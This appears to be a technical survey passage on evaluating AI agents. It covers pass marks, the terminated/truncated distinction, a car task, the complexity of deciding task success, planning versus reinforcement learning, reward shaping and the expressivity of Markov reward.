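The choice of pass mark, the minimum utility a run needs to pass, can change which agent looks better. In one of Payne's exercises, Agent A gets a utility of 8 with probability 0.4 and 11 with probability 0.6. Agent B gets 70 with probability 0.1, 9 with probability 0.2 and 10 with probability 0.7. The expected utility, or probability-weighted average, is 9.8 for A and 15.8 for B. With a pass mark of 10, B also passes more often, in 80 per cent of runs compared with 60 per cent for A. With a pass mark of 11, A still passes 60 per cent of the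 time, but B passes only 10 per cent. B's average is higher mostly because of its rare 70, which the pass rate treats the same as a score that just reaches the pass mark.

Thórisson and colleagues suggest that testers could replace utilities with several pass-or-fail tasks, assigned together with the goal of completing as many as possible. For example, if the agent should reach a state before time 2, and preferably sooner, the tester can add a second task of reaching it before time 1. Arrivals at times 1.1 and 1.9 would still score the same, so the tester needs more deadlines to tell them apart. Counting completed tasks also gives each deadline equal weight, which may not match what the tester wants.

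### How a task ends

A run usually has to stop before anyone can judge it. Payne's definitions apply only to runs that have ended, so a run that a tester cuts short counts as neither a success nor a failure under them. Thórisson and colleagues mention a third status, "in progress", alongside success and failure. Testers often have to stop a run that is still in progress, and they need to distinguish this from a real ending.

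*Gymnasium* (2024) describes an interface for reinforcement-learning environments that makes this distinction. After each action, the environment returns an observation, a reward and two true-or-false signals, "terminated" and "truncated". The Farama Foundation, which maintains the software, defines "terminated" as true when the run reaches a terminal state that belongs to the task. This state can be good or bad, such as reaching the goal or moving into lava, so the signal alone does not indicate success. "Truncated" is true when a condition outside the task stops the run, typically a limit on the number of steps.

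Older versions had a single "done" signal, and many programs treated every ending alike. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains why this harms learning. Many learning algorithms estimate the value of an action as its immediate reward plus a discounted estimate of later rewards. The second part is zero at a terminal state because nothing follows it, whereas a truncated run would have had more to come if it had continued.

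Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 at every step, the task never ends, and the discount factor is 0.99. Each state is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and a correct update gives 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If the program treats a time limit as a real ending, the last update gives only 1. When the agent can't observe the time, it may learn a value of 100 for a state in one run and 1 for the same state in another. In July 2022, the foundation checked the top four search results for tutorials on DQN, a common learning algorithm, and found that only one handled this correctly. It rejected changes that would have let old programs keep running, because those programs would have kept treating time limits as real endings without any error message.

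In some tasks, truncation is the best result an agent can get. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* describes a maintenance task in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. The run terminates in failure if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. Otherwise, the environment truncates the run after 500 steps. A tester who requires 500 steps counts reaching this limit as a pass, but for the learning algorithm it is neither success nor failure, because the pole could have stayed up longer.

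It can also be unclear whether an ending is a termination or a truncation. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* lists a robot going out of bounds as an example of truncation, but in the cart task, leaving the visible area at 2.4 units counts as termination. The choice affects what the agent learns. With termination, reaching the edge is as bad as dropping the pole, because no more rewards can follow. With truncation, the algorithm learns as if the rewards would have continued, so the agent has no reason to stay away from the edge.

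A time limit can instead be part of the task. If the task is to deliver a parcel by noon, an agent that hasn't done so by then has failed, and the run terminates. In such cases, the foundation recommends including the time remaining in the agent's observations, because the best action at 11:59 may differ from the best action at 9:00 even if everything else is the same.

Testers who count every truncated run as a failure in effect add a deadline to the task. Suppose an agent succeeds in 50 of 100 attempts, fails in 20 and runs out of time in 30. Its success rate without a time limit could be anything from 50 to 80 per cent, so the reported 50 per cent is correct for the task with the deadline but only a lower bound for the task without one. This matters for Terminal-Bench, where Buchanan and colleagues found many timeouts.

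### The car example

The simulated car task from the first section combines several criteria. The car has a mass of 2 kilograms and starts at rest with 10 joules of energy, and the agent can set its power from 0 to 10 watts. To reach the goal state, the car must meet three conditions, on position, time and energy, at the same moment.

Thórisson and colleagues give two solutions, but neither meets the goal they set. The full-power run leaves the car with no energy. The run at 0.15 watts leaves it with 8.52 joules, but the car arrives after 9.865 seconds, almost twice the time allowed. Their calculations are correct, so their only mistake is calling these runs solutions.

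It is possible to work out which constant powers do succeed. There is no friction, so all the energy the car uses becomes energy of motion. After t seconds at constant power P, this gives ½mv² = Pt. With a mass of 2, the velocity is v = √(Pt). Adding up the velocity over time gives the distance travelled, (2/3)√P · t^(3/2). The car has to travel 8 metres, from position 2 to position 10, so it arrives when

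t = (12/√P)^(2/3).

This is the same as t³ = 144/P. To arrive within 5 seconds, the car needs P > 144/125, or about 1.15 watts. The energy it uses is Pt, and keeping this below 10 joules requires 144P² < 1000, so P must be less than about 2.64 watts. Only constant powers between these two values succeed, and these make up about 15 per cent of the available range.

| Policy | Arrival (seconds) | Energy left (joules) | Result |
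|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 W throughout | 9.87 | 8.52 | Too late |
| 1 W throughout | 5.24 | 4.76 | Too late |
| 2 W throughout | 4.16 | 1.68 | Success |
| 3 W until the energy runs out | 3.64 | 0 | No energy left |
| 10 W until the energy runs out | 2.86 | 0 | No energy left |
| 10 W for 0.9 seconds, then coasting | 2.97 | 1 | Success |

Spending energy early is better than using constant power, because it gives the car speed for the rest of the journey. If the agent uses full power until it has spent E joules and then coasts, the car arrives after E/30 + 8/√E seconds. With 4 joules, this is 4.13 seconds, which is slightly faster than with a constant 2 watts and uses less than half the energy. In Thorarensen and colleagues' framework, each task has such a curve, showing the least energy needed for each arrival time, so a tester can see how far an agent is from the best possible result. This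 car has no fastest successful run, because the energy must stay above 0. An agent can always spend a little more of what is left and arrive slightly sooner, so the arrival time can get as close as it likes to 2.863 seconds but never reach it.

The energy clause also makes up for a gap in the environment. The equations subtract the energy used at each step, but they don't stop the car when its energy reaches zero. Thórisson and colleagues assume that the car then coasts. In a program written directly from the equations, an agent could keep the power at 10 watts and arrive after 2.43 seconds with about −14 joules. Only the energy clause keeps this run from counting as a success. A tester who removed the clause to make the task easier would also let the car run on energy it doesn't have.

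The agent's only sensor reads the car's position, so it can't observe whether two of the three clauses hold. It can still succeed, since a constant 2 watts works whatever the sensor reads. If the agent has a memory, knows the starting values and gets readings at regular intervals, it can estimate the time by counting the readings and the energy by adding up its own power settings. An agent without a memory can't do this, so when it sees the car pass position 10, it can't tell whether it has succeeded.

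Thórisson and colleagues say the task is easy to extend, for example by also requiring the car's velocity to become 0 or requiring the car to return to the start. Both extensions are impossible in the environment they describe. The car can never slow down or turn round, because the power can't be negative and there is no friction or brake. The framework of Thorarensen and colleagues avoids this problem with a reversible motor.

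### Deciding whether any agent can succeed

When every agent fails a task, the tester will want to know whether the task is possible. This is easiest to determine in an environment where the next state depends only on the current state and action, and where the tester has a complete list of states. If the environment is also deterministic, an achievement task is possible when some sequence of actions leads from the initial state to a goal state.

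If an action can have several results, the tester can work backwards from the goal states. They mark these states, then repeatedly mark each state where some action is certain to lead to a marked state, until nothing changes. An agent can guarantee success if the initial state ends up marked. For a maintenance task, they mark the bad states first, then repeatedly mark each state where every action might lead to a marked one. The task is possible if the initial state remains unmarked. Each round except the last marks at least one new state, so the number of states limits the number of rounds.

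But the list of states can be very long. Thirty yes-or-no variables give more than a billion states. Stewart cites an earlier result that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete when the input describes states by such variables instead of listing them. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, however long the calculation takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is one of the hardest in this class, because every other problem in the class can be translated into it.

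Stewart studied environments where the next state can depend on the whole history, as in Wooldridge's definition of τ. The agent has to succeed on every run, and a run may have at most b actions, where b counts towards the length of the input. The results are the same for achievement and maintenance tasks:

| States | Actions | At most b steps | At most 2ᵇ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any number | Trivial | Trivial |
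| 2 | 1 | P-complete | DEXPTIME-complete |
| 2 | 2 or more | NP-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |
| 3 or more | 1 | co-NP-complete | co-NEXPTIME-complete |
| 3 or more | 2 or more | PSPACE-complete | NEXPSPACE-complete |

P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a "yes" answer in polynomial time, given the right evidence, and co-NP is the same for "no" answers. The classes in the last column are their counterparts with exponentially more time or memory.

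In an achievement task with two states, "goal" and "not yet", the agent sees only "not yet" until it succeeds. It therefore learns nothing from the environment, and its plan is a list of actions. Someone who guesses the right list can check it quickly, which puts the problem in NP. With three states, the environment can respond in two ways without ending the task, and the agent's plan has to cover both. After 20 actions there may be over a million histories to plan for. If there is only one action, the agent has no choices, and a single failed run proves that it can't guarantee success, which puts the problem in co-NP.

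Three states and two actions are enough to make the problem this hard because τ can depend on everything that has happened so far. A tester therefore can't assume a task is simple just because its environment has few states.

If one successful run is enough, the case with three states and two actions drops from PSPACE-complete to NP-complete, because the run is evidence that someone can check. But removing the limit on the length of runs makes the problem undecidable, meaning no program can give the right answer in every case.

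No general method can decide whether an agent will succeed in every task-environment, even if each has only two states and one action. Let τ simulate a computer program, running one step per action. The environment's state is "running" until the program stops, and then "stopped". If the task is to reach "stopped", the agent succeeds exactly when the program stops, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can decide for every program whether it stops. A tester who waits can confirm success at this task but not failure. If the task is instead to avoid "stopped" forever, waiting can confirm only failure.

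A deadline makes these questions decidable, but computing the answer may still take too long. Testers therefore often show that a task is possible by solving it themselves. This is enough in a deterministic environment, where repeating the same actions gives the same run. If chance is involved, solving the task once shows that success is possible, but not that any agent can guarantee it.

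## A goal stated at the start or rewards met along the way

Even when a task is possible, an agent may fail it because it does not know what the task is or how its actions change the environment. A classical planner receives both its goal and a full description of the rules. A reinforcement learner has only the sporadic hints about its task that Bieger and colleagues mention, and it usually has to work out the rules by acting. A tester who compares their scores therefore has to separate the effects of these two differences.

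### A planning problem and its validator

*Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (Koenig, 1997) describes classical planning as a search on a known graph. The states are points, the actions are arrows between them, and the planner has to find a path from the current point to a goal point. Because nothing is uncertain, the agent can follow this path without checking what its actions have done.

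Researchers usually write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998. Here is a small example, a chain of positions in which one action advances the agent by one position and the other returns it to the start:

```
(define (domain chain)
  (:predicates (at ?x) (next ?x ?y) (start ?x))
  (:action advance
    :parameters (?x ?y)
    :precondition (and (at ?x) (next ?x ?y))
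    :effect (and (not (at ?x)) (at ?y)))
  (:action return
    :parameters (?x ?s)
    :precondition (and (at ?x) (start ?s))
    :effect (and (not (at ?x)) (at ?s))))

(define (problem chain-3)
  (:domain chain)
  (:objects p0 p1 p2 p3)
  (:init (at p0) (start p0)
         (next p0 p1) (next p1 p2) (next p2 p3))
  (:goal (at p3)))
```

The names with question marks are variables. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. To advance from p0 to p1, the agent must be at p0, and p1 must come next. Afterwards it is at p1 and no longer at p0. In the notation of Thórisson and colleagues, the two actions are the dynamics F, the "init" line is the initial state S₀, and the "goal" line is a partial state that belongs to the task.

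One plan for this problem is to advance from p0 to p1, from p1 to p2, and from p2 to p3. A validator, a program that checks plans, starts with the facts in the "init" line. For each action in turn, it confirms that all the preconditions are among the current facts, removes the facts that the action makes false, and adds those it makes true. After the last action, it checks whether the goal is among the current facts. If the plan skipped the middle step, the validator would reject it at the second action, because the agent would be at p1, not p2. If the plan stopped at p2, every action would be possible but the goal would still be false.

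The validator can check a plan without any record of how the planner found it, and its work grows only with the plan's length and the size of the descriptions. Finding a plan can be much harder. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that even deciding whether one exists is PSPACE-complete when true-or-false facts describe the states. The planner and the validator also receive the same goal, so the planner has every criterion that the validator will apply.

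However, a validator checks a plan only against the PDDL description. If the agent is a robot whose wheels sometimes slip, the plan above is valid but may leave the robot at p2. The validator also accepts wasteful plans, such as one that begins with a hundred moves from p0 back to p0, unless the tester limits the plan's length.

### The same chain as a Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning uses a different description, the Markov decision process (MDP). Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as

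M = ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩.

S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. The discount factor γ (gamma) is at least 0 and less than 1. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ, and the agent should maximize the expected total of these discounted rewards. For the chain, R is 1 for the step that reaches the last position and 0 for every other step.

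An MDP describes the environment and the task completely, but the learner usually doesn't get this description. It gets only an observation and a numerical reward after each action. An agent given all of M could compute the best policy without taking any action, as a planner does. The chain is a learning problem only because the tester withholds the transition function T and the reward function R.

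The chain's reward is sparse because it is 0 at every step until the agent reaches the end. A dense reward, such as a positive reward for every advance, would give the agent useful information at most steps. In *A New AI Evaluation Cosmos*, Hernández-Orallo, Baroni and colleagues (2017) reviewed the test platforms that companies and universities had recently released and found that most used this exchange of observations, actions and rewards. It seemed to them that every task could take this form, though researchers have since found tasks that no reward of the usual kind can express.

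### Twenty actions, 230 actions or two million

Suppose the chain has 20 steps. At each position the agent has two buttons, one that advances it and one that returns it to the start. The wiring varies, so the left button may advance the agent at one position and send it back at the next.

A planner has the wiring diagram, so it finds the 20 correct buttons and the agent presses them in order.

A systematic explorer doesn't have the diagram but remembers what each button did. In the worst case, it tries the wrong button first at every position. At position k this costs one action for the mistake, k actions to walk back from the start along the part it already knows, and one action to advance. Adding this up over positions 0 to n − 1 gives

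n(n + 1)/2 + n,

which is 230 for n = 20. If the explorer guesses right half the time, it needs 125 actions on average.

An agent that presses buttons at random needs far longer. Let Eₖ be the average number of actions it takes to reach position k for the first time. To reach position k + 1, it must first reach k and then press a button. Half the time this sends it back to the start, and it has to begin again. Therefore

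Eₖ₊₁ = Eₖ + 1 + ½Eₖ₊₁, or Eₖ₊₁ = 2Eₖ + 2.

Starting from E₀ = 0, this gives 2, 6, 14 and so on, or 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 in general. For 20 steps, the average is 2,097,150 actions.

The planner's 20 actions measure the length of the route, not the work of finding it. A planner that remembers which positions it has considered has only 21 to look at. One that tries every sequence of button presses in order of length may have to consider all 2,097,150 sequences of up to 20 presses. Both planners act only 20 times because the search takes place inside the planner, so a tester who wants to measure search has to record computing time.

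The explorer spent up to 210 of its 230 actions learning the wiring, since the last 20 advances would have been enough if it had already known it. The random agent's two million actions reflect how long it takes to succeed by luck. The agent has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding within 230 actions, and if it does, it is no more likely to succeed on its next attempt.

In Koenig's version of this chain, the start has only the advancing action, which lowers the random agent's average to 1,572,862 actions. Koenig also shows that Edge Counting, a method without randomness, can need just as many actions on this chain. It always takes whichever action it has taken least often in the current state, so it tries the button that sends it back to the start as often as the one that advances it. Claude Shannon used Edge Counting in the late 1940s for an electronic mouse that searched a maze.

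Random action can be this slow even when mistakes don't lead back to the start. Koenig describes another chain where a mistake leads back only one position, but two of the three actions at most positions are mistakes. With 20 steps to the goal, random action takes 4,194,240 steps on average, about twice as long as in the chain where half of the actions lead back to the start.

### Not knowing the rules and not knowing the goal

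The explorer knew neither the rules nor the goal, since it didn't know in advance which position gave the reward. On the chain, only its ignorance of the rules made a difference. An agent that knows the rules but not where the reward is can walk to the end in at most 20 actions, passing every other position on the way. An agent that knows the reward is at the last position but doesn't know the rules may still need 230 actions.

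The opposite is true in other environments. Suppose that 20 switches each control one of 20 lamps. All the lamps are off at the start, and only one pattern of lit lamps gives a reward. An agent that knows the pattern but not the wiring can press each switch once to see which lamp it controls, and press it again if that lamp should be off. This takes at most 39 presses. An agent that has the wiring diagram but doesn't know the pattern may have to try all 1,048,576 patterns, including the one it starts with, which can take 1,048,575 presses.

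| What the agent knows | Chain of 20 steps | 20 lamps |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and goal | 20 | At most 20 |
| Goal only | At most 230 | At most 39 |
| Rules only | At most 20 | At most 1,048,575 |
| Neither | At most 230 | At most 1,048,575 |

A tester can fill in such a table for an actual agent by running it four times, once for each combination of the two pieces of information. Comparing a planner with a reinforcement learner covers only the top and bottom rows, so it can't show which missing piece of information caused the difference.

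An agent may also know the rules and the goal but not its own position. Koenig simulated a robot that had a map of a maze and knew where the goal was, but not where it had started or which way it was facing. In one maze, more than 1,100 starting positions and directions were consistent with what the robot first sensed. Over 500 mazes, a version that planned only one action ahead took 113 actions on average to reach the goal, while a version that planned further ahead took 50. The first version improved to 49 actions after about 16 runs through the same maze from the same start.

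### A reward at the goal or a cost for every step

A tester who wants an agent to find the shortest route to a goal can choose between two simple rewards. The agent can get 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, or it can lose 1 for every action until it gets there. With the goal reward, the tester needs a discount factor, γ, because without one a route of 20 steps and a route of two million both earn 1. If γ = 0.9, the 20-step route is worth 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.135, and any longer route is worth less. With the step penalty, the 20-step route is worth −20, and the tester doesn't need discounting.

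In an environment without chance, the same routes are best under both rewards, but the choice of reward can still greatly affect how long a learner takes to find the goal. In the early 1990s, Steven Whitehead proved that learners without prior knowledge could need exponentially many actions, yet other researchers reported good experimental results. In *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Koenig and Simmons (1993) explained the discrepancy by the choice of reward and of the learner's initial values.

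They analysed Q-learning, an algorithm that stores a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. This value estimates the total reward for taking that action and then acting as well as possible. In their version, the agent always takes the action with the highest value. If it receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it then makes the update

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′.

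Suppose all values start at 0 and only reaching the goal gives a reward. Every update then replaces 0 with 0 until the agent first reaches the goal. The agent retains no information about what it has tried, so at best it acts randomly, and reaching the goal this way takes millions of actions on the chain. If it breaks ties in a fixed way, such as always choosing the left button, it may cycle through the same states forever.

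With a penalty of 1 per step, the value of an action drops as soon as the agent tries it. Untried actions then look better, so the agent tries those next. Koenig and Simmons proved that the number of actions the agent takes before first reaching the goal grows at most in proportion to e × d, where e is the number of state-action pairs and d is the greatest distance from any state to the goal. For the 20-step chain, this product is 40 × 20 = 800. Even with the bound's constant factor, this is far below two million.

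Alternatively, the tester can keep the goal reward and start all values at 1 instead of 0. The agent is then optimistic about every action until experience lowers that action's estimated value. The same bound applies.

| Reward | Initial values | Actions before first reaching the goal, with n states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere | 0 | Can grow exponentially with n, on average |
| −1 for every action | 0 | At most proportional to n³ |
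| 1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere | 1 | At most proportional to n³ |

The bounds in the table assume at most n² actions in total. They also assume that the environment is deterministic and has a limited number of states, and that the agent can always observe its state, recognize a goal state when it is in one, and reach a goal from wherever it is. The bounds cover only the time until the agent first reaches a goal. The agent may need many more runs to learn the shortest route.

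No method that starts without knowing the rules can do fundamentally better in every environment of this kind. In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons describe a chain of n states in which each state has one action that advances and a separate action back to every earlier state. Any such method may try all the backward actions first, so it may need at least (n³ − n)/6 actions, or 1,540 for 21 states. Choosing actions at random in the 21-state chain would take more than 20! actions on average, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

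In some environments, though, a better memory helps a lot. Q-learning stores values but not a map of where each action leads. Koenig and Simmons compared it with a version that also builds a map and uses it to take the shortest known route to the next untried action. In one environment with 101 states, plain Q-learning can need 62,475 actions or more, while the version with a map never needs more than 3,974. Both agents get the same rewards, so the difference in their scores here reflects a difference between the agents.

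Chance makes the analysis harder. An agent may have to repeat an action many times to learn how likely each result is. If it is unlucky early, it may underestimate a good action and never try it again. In some environments, even the best policy takes exponentially many actions to reach the goal, so a slow agent isn't necessarily exploring badly. Koenig left these cases for later work. In 1998, Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh showed that a polynomial amount of experience is enough for a broad class of MDPs with chance, according to the list *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*.

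Chance can also make the two rewards favour different routes. Suppose that a short route takes 2 steps but has a 10 per cent chance of trapping the agent for ever, while a safe route takes 10 steps. With a goal reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the short route is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the safe one only 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, so the short route is better. With a reward of −1 per step and no discounting, the safe route is better, because a trapped agent's losses grow without limit. If the task is to reach the goal in every run, the goal reward is the wrong one to use here, because an agent that maximises it will fail one run in ten on average.

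### Adding rewards without changing the best policy

Testers and designers can also make a sparse reward dense by adding further rewards, which is called reward shaping. Bahrpeyma notes that the agent trains on the sum of the original reward R and the added reward F but is evaluated on R alone. The added reward is therefore part of the task message and not the task.

Adding rewards carelessly can change what the agent should do. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for getting closer. It learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward each time it moved towards the goal. The same can happen on the chain if the agent gets an extra 1 for every advance. With γ = 0.99, an agent that walks to the end earns about 19 in total. One that walks to the last position before the end, returns to the start and repeats this forever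 earns about 95, so the best policy for the shaped reward is never to finish.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that avoids this problem. The designer chooses a potential Φ (the Greek letter phi), which gives each state a number, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from s to s′. If the potential is the agent's position on the chain, and discounting is ignored for simplicity, an advance earns 1 and a return from position 19 costs 19. A loop therefore earns nothing. With discounting, the added rewards over a run of T steps come to

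γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because all the terms in between cancel. The agent can't change Φ(s₀), since it depends only on where the run starts. If the run never ends and the potential has an upper and a lower limit, the other term shrinks towards zero. Every policy then gains or loses the same amount, so the best policies remain the best.

*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on having language models estimate an agent's progress, includes a proof that works with individual actions.

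The shaped value of each action is Q(s, a) − Φ(s), where Q(s, a) is its original value. Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in state s, subtracting it cannot change which action is best.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that adding rewards for transitions in any other form changes the best policy in at least one environment. A designer who knows more about the environment may still find other additions that leave its best policy unchanged.

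If runs can end, the potential of every final state should be zero. Suppose the potential measures closeness to the goal, and a side route leads from the start of the chain to a dead end in five steps. The dead end has a potential of 19, the goal has 20, and γ is 0.99. An agent that ends its run in the dead end keeps 19 × 0.99⁵, or about 18.1. Reaching the goal takes 20 steps and yields about 17.2, including the original reward, so the dead end gives a higher return. If both potentials are zero, the agent loses all the added credit on its last step wherever the run ends, and the goal is best again.

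The theorem covers which policies are best, not how quickly an agent finds one. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad potential can slow learning without limit, for example by drawing the agent away from the useful part of the environment. A good potential can speed learning up. Suppose the chain has a reward of −1 per step, no discounting, and a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal. An advance then earns 0 in total, while a return from position k earns −(k + 1). A plain Q-learner can tell the two buttons apart after trying the wrong one once, and reaches the goal in at most 230 actions, like the systematic explorer. It can't get down to 20, because a potential assigns values to states and doesn't show what an untried button does.

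Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one that gets no added rewards but starts with values based on the potential. This connects shaping to Koenig and Simmons's results. Starting all values at 1 has the same effect as starting them at 0 and adding a potential of 1 for every state except the goal. The added reward is then γ − 1 for each step that doesn't reach the goal, or −0.01 if γ is 0.99, so optimistic initial values are equivalent to a small penalty per step.

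Many designers do without the guarantee. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used simpler added rewards that may change the best policy. Some researchers now have language models write the rewards. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) acknowledges that the rewards in its experiments lack the potential form, and warns that a bonus for every step can encourage an agent to delay the end of a run. A one-time bonus can't produce a loop, but it can still make a detour worthwhile. If the end of the chain gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.99, a ten-step detour lowers the value of that reward by only about 0.08, so a bonus of 0.5 for visiting a side room outweighs the loss. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) keeps the guarantee by using a model's guidance to build the potential instead.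 If the model misjudges a state, the agent may learn more slowly, but the best policy stays the same.

### Sparse rewards in Atari games

For several years, Atari games were the best-known test of learning from sparse rewards. The Arcade Learning Environment, one of the platforms that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reviewed, lets agents play Atari 2600 games. In 2015, DeepMind's DQN did as well as a professional games tester on many of them but scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge. In that game, the player earns no points before fetching a key, which requires climbing down ladders, jumping over gaps and avoiding a moving skull. Random play almost never gets that far. A person can guess that the key is worth having from the picture, which gives information about the task that the rewards don't.

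In 2018, OpenAI passed the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge by giving its agent an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar screens. Go-Explore, from researchers at Uber, then scored more than 43,000 points, about nine times the human average. It recorded promising situations, returned to them by restoring a saved copy of the game, and then explored further. On the 20-step chain, restoring without using any actions would reduce the systematic explorer's worst case from 230 actions to 40, because it would never have to walk back from the start. Part of Go-Explore's improvement therefore came from changing what the agent could do in the environment. A later version learned to play its way back instead.

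In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard set, so sparse rewards in these games are no longer an open challenge. It needed nearly 80 billion frames of play, which is about 42 years at 60 frames per second. By 2022, DeepMind had a system that needed about 200 times fewer frames. Final scores alone would not show this improvement, because both systems beat the benchmark.

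### Equal scores, different abilities

Suppose a planner and a trained learner both reach the end of the 20-step chain in 20 actions. They have the same performance P in Bieger and colleagues' notation, P(X, A, K), but the planner got its knowledge K from the tester, while the learner got it from practice. The test shows that the planner can search a correct description of the environment and that the learner can find a route from experience. It doesn't show whether the planner could have discovered the wiring, or whether the learner could use a wiring diagram if it had one.

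The planner and the learner respond differently to a small change in the chain. If the tester swaps the two buttons at position 12 and gives the planner the new diagram, the planner still needs 20 actions. The learner needs 33, if it can still learn during the test, because it presses the old button, returns to the start, and walks back to position 12 to try the other one. If the tester makes the same swap without telling either of them, the learner again needs 33 actions, but the planner's agent fails because its thirteenth action takes it back to the start with only seven actions left.

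Failures are also hard to compare. When a planner with a correct description fails to find a plan that exists, its search was inadequate or it ran out of time or memory. A learner with a sparse reward may have failed only because it never met the reward. An agent that takes a million random actions on the chain has about a 62 per cent chance of receiving no reward. If it receives none, its score of 0 is no evidence of how well it would do if it knew the goal. A dense reward makes this kind of failure less likely, but the agent's success then depends partly on what the designer knew. For example, a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal contains the length of the shortest route from every position, which the designer must work out beforehand.

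To compare the planner and the learner fairly, a tester has to give them the same information or measure the work needed to get the missing information. For the learner, this means counting practice as well as the final run, because its 20 actions on the chain may have followed 230 actions of exploration. The planner may have had no practice, but someone had to write its description of the environment, and its score does not include the time this took.

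## What a reward can and cannot say about a task

A reward usually has to convey the task as well as guide the agent's learning. Even a perfect learner will do the wrong thing if its reward favours something other than what the tester wants. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study this problem by imagining Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, a learner who maximizes reward. They ask what a task is and, separately, which signal can express it to Bob. Researchers who define the task as the reward merge these questions, so they can't ask whether the reward is the right one.

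Abel and colleagues let Alice define a task in three ways. In their framework, a policy always takes the same action in the same state, and its value is the expected discounted sum of rewards from the initial state.

| Kind of task | What Alice specifies | When a reward expresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable policies | Which policies are good | All good policies have the same value, and every other policy has a lower one |
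| Ordering of policies | Which policies are better than which others | The values have the same order |
| Ordering of trajectories | Which sequences of N states and actions are better than which others | The discounted totals have the same order |

Both orderings can be partial, so Alice doesn't have to compare every pair. They also contain more information than a goal does. An agent that walks into a fire and one that never leaves the start both fail to reach the goal, but Alice may consider walking into the fire much worse.

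A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Abel and colleagues proved that for each kind of task there is some pair of environment and task that no Markov reward can express.

### A task without a Markov reward

Their main example has two states and two actions. Suppose a robot moves between two rooms, each with a red button and a green button, and pressing either button takes it to the other room. It starts in the left room. Its task is to press red in one room and green in the other, and Alice doesn't care which room gets which color.

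Let Lr and Lg be the rewards for pressing red and green in the left room, and Rr and Rg the rewards in the right room. A robot that always presses red on the left and green on the right earns

Lr + γRg + γ²Lr + γ³Rg + … = (Lr + γRg)/(1 − γ²).

The other three policies have the same denominator, so only the numerators matter:

| Left room | Right room | Acceptable? | Numerator of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
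| Red | Green | Yes | Lr + γRg |
| Green | Red | Yes | Lg + γRr |
| Red | Red | No | Lr + γRr |
| Green | Green | No | Lg + γRg |

The two acceptable numerators add up to Lr + Lg + γ(Rr + Rg), and so do the two unacceptable ones. So for every discount factor, the acceptable policies can't both have higher values than both unacceptable ones. Abel and colleagues note that changing where the buttons lead doesn't help either. The numerators are also the discounted totals of the four possible two-step trajectories, so for the same reason no reward can express the trajectory version of the task.

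A Markov reward fails because it gives each press a fixed value, whatever the robot does in the other room. The same problem occurs in a grid if the task is to keep moving in one direction and any of the four directions will do.

Abel and colleagues also consider a looser criterion, which lets acceptable policies differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. Suppose every policy is acceptable except pressing green in both rooms. A reward of 1 for red and 0 for green gives the acceptable policies numerators of 1 + γ, 1 and γ, and the unacceptable one 0, so it meets the looser criterion. No reward can meet the strict criterion, because if the three acceptable policies have equal value, then red and green must be worth the same in each room, and the fourth policy has that value too.

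The theorem does not show how common inexpressible tasks are. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates it too strongly, as if every finite environment had such a task. In an environment with only one state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others expresses any set of acceptable policies.

### Finding a reward when one exists

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. It first calculates how often each policy is expected to take each action in each state, with later occurrences discounted. A policy's value is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards. Since only the rewards are unknown, each requirement that one policy be better than another becomes a linear inequality. The algorithm then uses linear programming to look for rewards that satisfy every inequality.

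For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm only needs to check that they are better than their unacceptable neighbours, which are the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. An environment with four states and three actions has 3⁴ = 81 policies, but each policy has only eight neighbours. Checking these neighbours is enough because improving any unacceptable policy one state at a time eventually produces the best policy, and the last unacceptable policy along the way must be one of them.

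The algorithm takes polynomial time if rewards can be any numbers. If Alice can use only a few fixed values, such as 0 and 1, finding a reward for an ordering of policies is NP-hard. To use the algorithm, she needs a complete description of the environment and a list of acceptable policies. It is therefore more useful for checking whether a reward exists than for saving her the work of deciding how Bob should behave.

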